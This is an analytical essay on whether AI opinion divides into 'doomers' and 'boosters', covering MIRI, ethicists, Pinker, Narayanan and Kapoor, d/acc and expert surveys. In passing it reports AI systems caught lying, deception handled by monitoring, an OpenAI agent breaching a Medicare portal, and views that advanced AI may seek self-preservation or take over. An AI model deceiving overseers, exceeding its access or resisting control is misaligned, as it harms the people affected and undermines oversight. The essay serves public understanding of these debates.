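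The principle is sound. Nobody thinks that Merton's work on the Puritans refutes physics. Likewise, Gebru and Torres's point that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist does not refute his successors' views, but it is a reason to look for eugenic assumptions in their writing and object to any found there. The origin of a belief does affect how much weight testimony for it deserves. If a hundred experts all took a belief from the same few books, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached it independently. Fisher and Severini make this criticism of the surveys that Bostrom used to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, because about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' designers had run. MIRI's five steps, by contrast, do not rely on testimony, so a reader can check them regardless of who wrote them.

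### How much the camps share

Even if both camps expected godlike machines, a government would still have to decide whether to ban them. Galileo's judges shared his faith and still condemned him. Brennan, who has friends at Anthropic, describes regularly going to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. The guests' common background explains why they are at the same party, but doesn't make their disagreement smaller.

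A belief is not less likely to be true because companies profit from it. Drug makers profit from telling people that their drugs are strong, and some of the drugs are. Bender's word "unsubstantiated" is a better criticism than "convenient" because it can be answered with evidence. Marketing could explain why Altman would sign a statement on extinction and keep building AI, but it does not explain why Yudkowsky asks for the industry's main project to be made a crime.

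The shared-premise account fits Andreessen only in part, because "godlike machines are near" combines a claim that AI will be powerful with a claim that it will have a will of its own. Andreessen believes the first claim, at least at times. The manifesto calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", and the 2023 essay predicts that it will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". But he denies that AI will ever have aims of its own, which lets him call caution murder. This denial also separates him from some of his allies. Religion News Service reported that an early e/acc website declared "no affinity for biological humans". An accelerationist who welcomes our replacement by machines shares with Yudkowsky the premise that AI can have its own aims, while Andreessen sees it as a tool.

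The view that the two camps are real opponents also has a flaw, because it leaves out anyone who wants restraint without believing in a godlike machine. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, though he admits that this may be a failure of imagination. Yet on a page titled *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, If Anyone Builds It quotes him as saying that Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. Mitchell's complaint about OpenAI's security does not depend on superintelligence either. On the left, too, fear of AI is no longer confined to people who read Vinge. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

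## The positions that the two labels leave out

Shanahan and Mitchell want restraint but do not believe in a godlike machine, and many other people also fit neither label. Some study what AI already does to poor and badly paid people, some fear the technology they are building, and some think the industry has oversold it. Many of these views contradict one another, so they do not form a single moderate position between the doomers and the boosters.

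### Ethics and safety without the stereotypes

Bristow and colleagues give the fullest account of the ethicists who disappeared from the popular story and of the safety researchers they quarrelled with. They begin with the stereotypes, but advise readers who are short of time to skip to the debunking.

The stereotypical AI ethicist cares about social harms such as inequality, bias, the mistreatment of workers and environmental damage. She thinks technology reflects and amplifies people's existing prejudices, dismisses the recent excitement about AI as hype, and holds developers responsible for what they build. She strongly dislikes effective altruism, which motivates the stereotypical safety researcher. He cares mainly about preventing human extinction, which he treats as a technical problem of getting a machine's goals right. He thinks the excitement is justified, and he expects geopolitics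 and competition to settle much of the outcome whatever developers do.

The division into two camps is partly accurate. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers and ethicists do disagree about rogue systems. Safety researchers generally think that if the technology keeps developing, people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethicists generally think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Many of their other disagreements follow from this one, including those about how urgent the problem is, how to divide the money, which regulations are proportionate and whether people who talk about extinction are sincere.

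The two groups would hold different values even if they agreed on the odds. Safety research has the broadly utilitarian aim of protecting the greatest number of people, including those not yet born. Ethicists give priority to the people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues add that technical problems are easier than social ones, yet ethicists have more faith in what developers can do. MIRI would reject the claim that technical problems are easier, because it regards alignment as a technical problem that could take generations to solve.

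The two groups agree more than their quarrel makes it seem. Both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and blame competitive pressure and weak accountability. They support many of the same policies, such as impact assessments. Both also worry that flaws designed into AI now will be hard to remove later, a problem known as lock-in.

Bristow and colleagues then list issues on which views vary without following the line between the two groups:

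- whether AI will soon do most economically useful tasks
- whether anyone can put a number on intelligence
- whether recent generative AI is a real step change
- whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic
- how much control people have over where technology goes
- whether there is a global race to build the most advanced systems, and what follows if there is
- whether companies gain from talk of extinction
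- how much control individuals should have over AI systems
- whether openly released models will pose a serious risk

They give Andreessen as one example of a person who fits neither stereotype. They also name groups left out of the quarrel between ethics and safety, including regulators, security professionals, open-source developers, libertarians and "the majority world", a term for the countries where most people live. The political left and right each have people on both sides of the question of uncontrollable AI. In the abstract they published that October, Bristow and colleagues applied the same point to the dispute between accelerationists and the cautious.

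The paper does not estimate how many people hold each combination of views, so readers cannot tell which combinations are common. It also omits some references to protect individuals, so outsiders cannot check several of its claims about how the two groups treat each other.

The case for dealing with present harms first does not depend on any forecast. The victims already exist, and lawyers can put the evidence before a court. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, learned in 2022 that AI companies had trained their systems on his own writing and helped to start the first lawsuits over the practice. By September 2026 there were 142 such cases in the United States. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, complains that catastrophes borrowed from science fiction "don't illuminate paths to realistic policy change". He does expect that AI could cause a catastrophe, but thinks a failure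 of alignment is much likelier to cause one than a machine with evil intentions. (MIRI's argument does not need evil intentions either.)

*How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, objects to the industry's goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people. It argues that this goal rewards the imitation of humans and concentrates power in an engineering elite. It favors tools that help people create and cooperate. Kate Crawford, who had attacked the futurists in 2016, is a co-author.

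Safety researchers reply that this work matters little if AI causes a catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues answer that progress on one set of problems probably helps with the other, and this argument has some merit. An inspector who can demand a company's records about a hiring algorithm has most of the powers she would need to demand its records about a dangerous model. But a foundation that can afford only one of two research projects has to choose, and the two sides still disagree about how often such choices arise.

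### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks present harms may lead to catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) she separates a "decisive" risk, in which an uncontrollable superintelligence takes over, from an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, AI weakens a society through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These harms worsen one another until the society collapses permanently after a shock that a stronger one would have survived.

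Suppose forged videos have taught voters to distrust every election result, automated attacks keep interrupting payments, and lost wages have shrunk the tax base. A pandemic then arrives, and officials can neither persuade people to follow their advice nor pay for a response. No machine has seized power, and MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence would not have prevented any of this.

The main objection to the idea is that almost any harm can be called existential if it might combine with enough others. Societies have also often come through several troubles at once. A defender can reply that the hypothesis claims harms are connected, and that people can investigate whether they are. If societies recover from each shock as quickly as from the last, the harms are not accumulating. Kasirzadeh's view also gives ethicists and safety researchers a reason to read each other's work, since she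 holds that the harms ethicists study could lead to the disaster that safety researchers fear.

### The view that AI is oversold

Emily Bender rejects the premise these disputes share, that AI is one thing whose power people can argue about. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a name for the varied problems they hoped to study at a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956, one that would appeal to a funder and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. The same name now covers systems that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces and write essays. Bender calls this lumping part of the sales pitch. For example, a hospital manager who buys a chatbot because "AI" can predict protein shapes is making the mistake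 she warns about.

Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, go on to attack people who admit the harms but want to keep room for responsible use, a middle ground they call "untenable". They say they are criticizing the companies and the governments in thrall to them, and that users wrongly hear this as an accusation of being bad people. Like McCabe on liberal Christians, they regard the people in between as confused. But the two ends attack the middle for different reasons, since accelerationists who dislike moderate rules do so because they think the technology is wonderful.

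Anyone who says that AI is oversold has to account for how fast it has improved. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated such failures as significant, while Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worries about extinction, predicted that larger models would overcome them. Alexander (2026) recounts in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-4 could do the sum, and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Aaronson, who has spent years deflating hype about quantum computers, thinks events have largely proved him right about those but have already proved many naysayers wrong about AI, as he writes in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*

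Alexander also points out that the models that translate best tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in either. Bender is right that a protein predictor and a face matcher are separate products, but large language models do seem to be one technology with many uses. A sceptic can still reply that a clever machine may not be worth its costs, or may be sold for jobs it does badly. The evidence is consistent with those claims, but not with the claim that the machines would stop improving.

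### Safety without doom

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, accepts that AI is dangerous and supports safeguards, but he rejects the stories about extinction. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his earlier complaint that the people who tell these stories start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another.

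There is some simple arithmetic behind this complaint. If an argument has five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right whenever the ones before it are, the conclusion has a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Someone who found every step of a five-step case like MIRI's convincing should therefore still doubt the whole. But the calculation helps Pinker less than it seems to. If several different chains lead to the same disaster, the total probability is higher than any one chain suggests, and a one-in-three chance of extinction would be reason enough for drastic action. One in three is also the top of Alexander's range. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) reports that Alexander has put the probability that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three.

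In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that public debates are a spectator sport and "reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy". He still considered most doomer scenarios preposterous, starting with the old thought experiment of an AI that turns our bodies into paperclips, but he distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person.

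In the first of the letter's four arguments, Pinker says that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and smart people to a superintelligence that would know everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replies that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects progress to level off someday but sees no reason to think it will do so just below the human level.

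Alexander and Pinker have each answered a stronger claim than the other's argument requires. Alexander's argument requires only a machine much better than people at most things, not one that knows everything. Pinker's could hold even if AI progressed past the human level, as long as experiments slowed a superintelligence down enough for people to notice what it was doing. MIRI concedes that experiments take time, so the useful question is how long they would take.

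By the end of November, Robbins (2026) had parodied the exchange in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, which judges the two men in the novelist's voice. Her Rand observes that both think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. They differ over the means, with Pinker preferring legal liability and a self-regulating industry body with state backing, and Alexander wanting limits on computing power. The piece is satire, and its Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails, so the agreement is not complete. But the two positions are closer than the words "paranoid" and "preposterous" would suggest.

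One can fairly ask Pinker why AI should need special safety work if the worst scenarios are fantasy. The reply is that engineers fit brakes without believing that every car will crash. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that ordinary dangers deserve attention, such as an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. He thinks the laboratories' fixation on a machine god makes such dangers worse. After a podcast host titled a conversation with Aaronson "Against AI Doomerism", Aaronson, who took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, noted in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* that his views were a bit more complicated than that.

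### AI as normal technology

Pinker disputes how intelligent machines could become, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think the more important question is how quickly people can put them to use. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes AI as a tool that people can shape. They think utopians and doomsayers both tend to treat it as a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be small.

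The case for seeing AI as a normal technology rests on the delay between inventing a technology and changing an economy with it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and trained people to work in them. On this view, AI will also spread only as fast as laws, training and habits change, which leaves time to notice and correct problems. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns readers not to adopt the view because a new model has disappointed them. The view is about how technology spreads, so one model's success or failure would not settle whether it is right.

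oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the same could be said of many true beliefs. Prospect reports a better objection by setting the pair against Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, who said that researchers were already catching AI systems in lies. No one has ever caught a dynamo lying. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, to be handled by monitoring systems and restricting what they can do. Whether that is enough depends on how far the systems outstrip the people monitoring them, so the argument comes back to the question that divides Pinker and Alexander.

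In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani in founding a research organisation called STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) places STABL on a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects.

Many heads of AI companies score high on power and low on bottlenecks, since they expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main defence. People who score low on power and high on bottlenecks understand the bottlenecks well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want technology to fit them. STABL scores high on both. People who score low on both presumably seldom join debates about AI.

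Medicine shows how the positions differ. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Her opponent replies that clinical trials take years and will delay the cures, and he takes the argument no further. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the obstacle, but they would go on to ask whether simulation could replace part of a trial and how regulators could work faster without becoming careless. They also want societies to become more resilient to misuse and accidents, because they expect powerful models to be widely available whatever any one developer does.

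One objection is that organisations which redesign themselves in a hurry break controls they later miss. Neely (2026), who advises companies, grants this in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* but replies that doing nothing is not neutral either, because staff start using the tools anyway. A more serious objection is that AI may automate AI research and so overwhelm the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues tested this and report that AI systems have improved rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, but that expert reviewers rejected the research papers leading systems produced on open-ended questions. They plan to repeat the tests, which is sensible because the result may not last long.

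This position may also have more support than its founders think. Contributors to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* complain that there are detailed plans for building and aligning superintelligence but hardly any for preparing society for it. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *human resilience in the age of ai* (2026) reports that most of the 386 experts it canvassed wanted a similar programme of preparation, starting with institutions.

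### Workers, and people outside the rich countries

Not all trade unions fit in the corner where people defend existing professions, though it is the natural place to put them. Members of the Writers Guild of America did not need to agree on when superintelligence would arrive to go on strike in 2023. After 148 days they won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from counting machine-written text as literary material, which would have reduced writers' pay and credit. A writer may still use AI if the company agrees. The strongest argument for this approach is that the people who do a job know which parts of it a machine does badly, and a contract can be revised every few years as the machines change.

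Kapoor and colleagues would object that protecting a profession can keep a useful technology from the public, citing resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. The objection applies to some unions, but the writers' contract settled who decides when to use the tool and who gets paid, without banning it.

In May 2023 more than 150 people met in Nairobi and pledged to form a union of content moderators. Their work had supported the AI systems of Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, and some of them had read or watched horrifying material for low pay. They had good reason to know how much human labour AI depended on, and they were not warning that it was too powerful.

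Governments in poorer countries also worry about missing out on AI. The African Union's 2024 continental strategy calls for computing power, skills and data in African languages, so that the continent does not just consume systems built by others. An official who holds this view can distrust Silicon Valley's power as much as any ethicist and still want more AI sooner. Bristow and colleagues list fair global access to advanced technology among the subjects that the quarrel between the two camps crowds out.

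China, moderators in Nairobi and ministers in Addis Ababa all have different interests, so "the rest of the world" should not be treated as one more camp. That is a reason to ask each of them for their views, which the English-language guides to the debate mostly leave out.

### Fearing AI and building it

Dario Amodei's belief that AI's dangers and benefits are both enormous explains why he wants somebody to build it carefully, but not why he should be the one. Anthropic's published argument for building it starts from the premise that powerful AI is coming whatever any single company does. If so, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders than for all the leaders to be developers who care less. A company at the front can study the most capable systems, show that safeguards are compatible with making money, and speak to governments with some authority.

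Critics often answer that AI company leaders' warnings are a sales technique or a bid for helpful regulation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many of these leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and some before the industry existed. That is good evidence that they are sincere, but sincere warnings can still be profitable, so the bootleggers-and-Baptists problem remains.

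O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to the argument itself. He says that technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect the rest of us from it. Any laboratory can reason this way, including a reckless one that believes it is careful, and each new entrant makes the others hurry.

Like Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares think that if one careful company stops, careless ones will carry on. They conclude that governments must stop everyone, whereas he concluded that he had to take part. The difference depends on whether governments can be persuaded to act, and Amodei's recent calls for governments to slow the whole industry have brought him closer to their position. If such rules took effect, builders who had relied on the inevitability argument would lose their main excuse for going fast.

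Some people who build AI do not share this fear. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded a company to automate work, treated *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for doom. They judged that it offers little evidence and relies on "vague theoretical arguments", parables and analogies.

### Defensive acceleration

On 27 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done immense good and that delaying it does harm, but he thought it matters which technologies people speed up. He proposed combining speed with caution through "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". It means accelerating technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack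 them, such as vaccines, air filters that stop infections spreading, software that is hard to break into and tools that help readers to spot false claims.

Buterin's best argument is that small communities can govern themselves without submitting to a protector where defence is easy. He gives the example of Switzerland, which is protected by its mountains. Making defence easier would therefore make the world safer without requiring a global authority powerful enough to police every laboratory. Accelerationists fear such an authority most, and MIRI's ban might require one.

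Many tools can be used for both attack and defence. An AI system that finds a flaw in a bank's software helps whoever runs it, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals might get past any defence people had prepared. Buterin, who calls himself a techno-optimist, conceded early on that AI differs from other technologies and needs special care. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested that if weaker measures failed, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. This proposal is close to MIRI's "off switch".

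### Four questions and sixteen answers

Four yes/no questions about AI have 16 possible combinations of answers, more than the two labels can distinguish. The questions are whether AGI is near (say, within ten years), whether loss of control over AI is more likely than not, whether the power of AI companies is a main danger, and whether development should slow down.

The usual "doomer" answers yes, yes, no, yes, because he thinks the machine is dangerous no matter who owns it. The usual "booster" answers yes, no, no, no. The other fourteen combinations have no name, though few of them are unreasonable. For example, someone who answers yes, yes, no, no might be an accelerationist who wants machines to replace us.

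| Who | AGI near? | Loss of control likely? | Company power a main danger? | Slow down? | In their words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No claim | Yes | No | Yes | "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" |
| Amodei | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Reject the term | No | Unclear | No | "Resilience, the most neglected component today, must become central" |
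| Bender and Muldowney | No | No | Yes | Yes | "governments more and more in the thrall of those companies" |
| LeCun | No | No | Yes | No | "a small number of companies will control AI" |
| Barnett and colleagues | No | No | Unclear | No | "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world" |

Some placements need explaining because one quotation cannot support a whole row. Amodei wrote in 2024 that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026. He has put the chance of things going really badly at about 25%, which is alarming but not "likely", and in a January 2026 essay he listed AI companies among those who might use the technology to seize power. LeCun's words come from an October 2023 post in which he told Tegmark and others that their campaign would lead to this catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues have a "no" on AGI because Erdil argued in 2025 that it was probably decades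 away. Their "no" on slowing down, like that of Kapoor and colleagues, is inferred from what they do and criticise. Bender and Muldowney want people to refuse these systems, which goes further than slowing them down.

Amodei, the leading doomer in AFP's guide, differs from the usual doomer on two of the four questions. LeCun and Bender agree on the first three and disagree on the last. LeCun thinks publishing models openly would stop a few companies from controlling AI, while Bender thinks the products themselves do the harm. Barnett and his colleagues are as keen to build AI as any booster, but at least one of them did not think AGI was near. None of the six gives all four of the booster's answers, though Andreessen comes close.

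The first column is the least useful. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on AGI being near, and Kapoor and colleagues do not think AGI marks a meaningful threshold. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects the work of researchers who dispute the concept itself, including whether "intelligence" and "generality" have definite meanings.

### What a simpler map should keep

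A table of sixteen positions is still a simplification, and a defender of "doomer" and "booster" could fairly say that every classification leaves something out and that no voter will memorise a table. How much to leave out depends on what the classification is for. A legislator counting votes on a bill needs to know what people want done and which harms they want to prevent, while a reader deciding whose forecast to trust needs to know what people expect AI to do. "Doomer" and "booster" serve neither of them well, because each word combines what a person expects with what that person wants, and the reader has to guess one from the other.

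Other simple maps leave out different information. The website Doom or Bloom arranges some forty public figures between those two words. Near the doom end, Ed Zitron comes directly after Kokotajlo and just before Hinton, although Zitron thinks generative AI is much weaker than its makers say and the other two fear that AI will become too strong. The arrangement shows that all three are gloomy, but not that their reasons differ.

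From the New World sorts people by how much spiritual significance they give to AI. It groups hardcore accelerationists with doomers, because both expect AI to transform human destiny, and optimists with people who have short-term concerns, because both see AI as one more shift in technology. This is a fair guide to what people expect, but it would group LeCun with Bender, who would be on opposite sides of a vote about slowing AI down. The chart by Kapoor and colleagues has the same limit, since some people in its determinist corner want to outlaw what others in that corner sell.

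A description of a person that has room for only two facts should therefore give what she expects and what she wants done. Amodei thinks AI may escape control, and builds it, while LeCun thinks talk of extinction is nonsense and wants AI open to everyone. Both men could recognise themselves in these descriptions, whereas Amodei says he does not recognise himself in the label "doomer".

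## Do expert and public opinions on AI fall into two groups?

A few famous people who fit neither label show only that the labels have exceptions. Finding out whether most people fit them requires asking many people the same questions and checking whether their answers form two patterns.

Opinion on AI would fall into two camps if survey answers formed two separate clusters and people's answers to different questions were correlated. The answers would form clusters if, for example, nearly all researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe close to either zero or certainty. If most gave a middling figure, and fewer and fewer gave answers further from it in either direction, the field would have a range of opinion instead. The answers would be correlated if someone who fears extinction would also reliably want a slowdown and expect little good from AI. Correlation isn't enough without the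 clusters, just as the tendency of taller people to weigh more doesn't divide people into two types.

### Researchers who expect both good and harm

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, which they published in a journal two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They asked them to suppose that someone builds machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

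Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance. Overall, 64% thought both extremes were possible. The median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and more than a third of respondents put it at 10% or higher. Someone who expects AI to turn out well but sees a 10% chance of something like extinction could be called either a booster or a doomer.

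Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred speed | Share of researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Four in five respondents chose one of the three middle answers. While 35% wanted slower progress and 39% wanted faster progress, most people on each side wanted only a modest change. The 16% who wanted much faster progress are the closest thing to a camp in these figures, and no group of similar size wanted much slower progress.

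The answers also moved slightly away from the extremes. In the summer of 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 38% in October 2023. The average chance given to an extremely good outcome fell a little too. The open letters, the Munk Debate and the first press guides to the factions all came between the two surveys. The 2022 survey was much smaller and covered only two conferences, so the shift may be partly due to differences in who answered, but the results show no sign of the field splitting in two.

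The same respondents worried about issues raised by both AI ethics and AI safety. Asked about eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, most thought these deserved substantial or extreme concern: false information, such as deepfakes (86%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%), and worsening inequality (71%). Seventy per cent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49% in 2016. Yet 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

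This is the newest wave that Grace and colleagues have published, and its forecasts are already out of date. Respondents ranked solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, among the most distant of 39 tasks, but an OpenAI model has since solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. They gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The figures are a better guide to the spread of opinion in 2023 than to what AI will do.

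Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to questions that ask researchers to put a probability on extinction, and connects the survey with effective altruism. This objection has some merit, because people who would never have raised the subject have to give a number. A team at University College London avoided the problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorting the replies by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not" and reports that the replies told "a very different story".

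The two results are compatible. A homeowner can put the chance of a fire at 5%, buy insurance, and still name her mortgage when asked what worries her. But quoting only the 5% can make the profession look full of doomers, while quoting only the open answers can make it look free of them.

Researchers may have grown more cautious since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is well above the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, though Grace and colleagues asked about optimism and did not offer stopping as an answer. Sandle takes the result as a sign that unease is no longer confined to a small group of campaigners, but by the 2023 figures it already extended beyond them.

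### A question with two peaks

Experts split into two groups on at least one question about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 experts how many actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035. Of these, 46% said a few, while the other 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to have that ability. Hardly anyone chose an answer in between.

The Council suggests that the two groups hold incompatible views of the technology. One expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which only a few can afford. The other expects new algorithms or chips to make powerful models small and cheap. This division is real, but it has little to do with hope or fear. Someone who expects a few companies to control AI might welcome that because they would be easier to regulate, or dread it, as LeCun does.

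### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

The best evidence for two camps among experts comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which concludes that AI experts hold one of two "world views". Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

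Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a major conference, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Only 87 respondents reached the last third of the questionnaire. To write the questionnaire, Field used a language model to extract the main objections to worrying about AI safety from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned them into nine statements that respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

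Field's clusters are groups of statements. Field linked two statements when the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be chance. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, because one answer then accounts for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in the other, though some of Field's links are stronger. Field did not group the respondents themselves, so nobody knows how many hold the whole "tool" view, the whole "agent" view, or parts of both.

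The published percentages show that many must hold parts of both. Among these experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which belongs to the "agent" view, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, which belongs to the "tool" view. Since

77 + 43 − 100 = 20,

at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. They need not be confused, because a risk can be both exaggerated and serious.

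The spread of the answers does not show two peaks either. If half of a group strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, would be 2, but the largest for any of Field's nine statements is 1.32. This rules out only the sharpest kind of division, since a group split evenly between plain "agree" and plain "disagree" would have a standard deviation of 1.

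In Field's results, safety researchers differ most from the other respondents, but the group was very small. All nine of its average scores are rounded multiples of one-seventh (1.86 is 13/7, and 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests that it had only seven people. Most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Field acknowledges that the sample is small and that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

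The questionnaire was also made from objections to AI safety, so it could show only the divisions that those objections produce. It had no statements about biased algorithms, copyright or the power of AI companies, though some respondents raised such subjects in free-text answers. One thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another described slow harms that add up, as Kasirzadeh does. Neither comment fits either cluster, and neither does the belief that some AI systems may deserve moral consideration for their own sake, which 57% shared and which had little connection with the other answers.

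Field suspects that much scepticism comes from ignorance. Sixty-three per cent of the experts had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were a little less likely to call the risks overstated. But the causation could run the other way, because people who already take a danger seriously are more likely to read about it. Field's own experiment doesn't support the ignorance explanation. Respondents rated the statements again after reading a short passage, in some cases a forceful warning about AI, and their answers hardly changed, though five minutes of reading can teach only a little.

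Other surveys have found that some opinions on AI go together, though not always as the labels predict. Doomers and boosters usually both expect AGI, so belief in AGI should be a poor guide to whether someone is optimistic about AI. But in a survey of AI researchers reported by Tech Brew (2025), those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. On copyright, a quarter of researchers in industry would let companies train AI on any publicly available data, compared with a fifth of the British public, and academics who study AI sided with the public. The survey's organisers complained that a wide range of views among researchers was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

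### Forecasters chosen because they disagreed

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI and whether discussion would reduce the disagreement. It recruited 22 participants. Eleven were "concerned" domain experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The other eleven, the "sceptics", included nine superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general.

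The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the median concerned participant estimated a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic estimated 0.1%. At the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said the arguments had not caused any change in their estimates.

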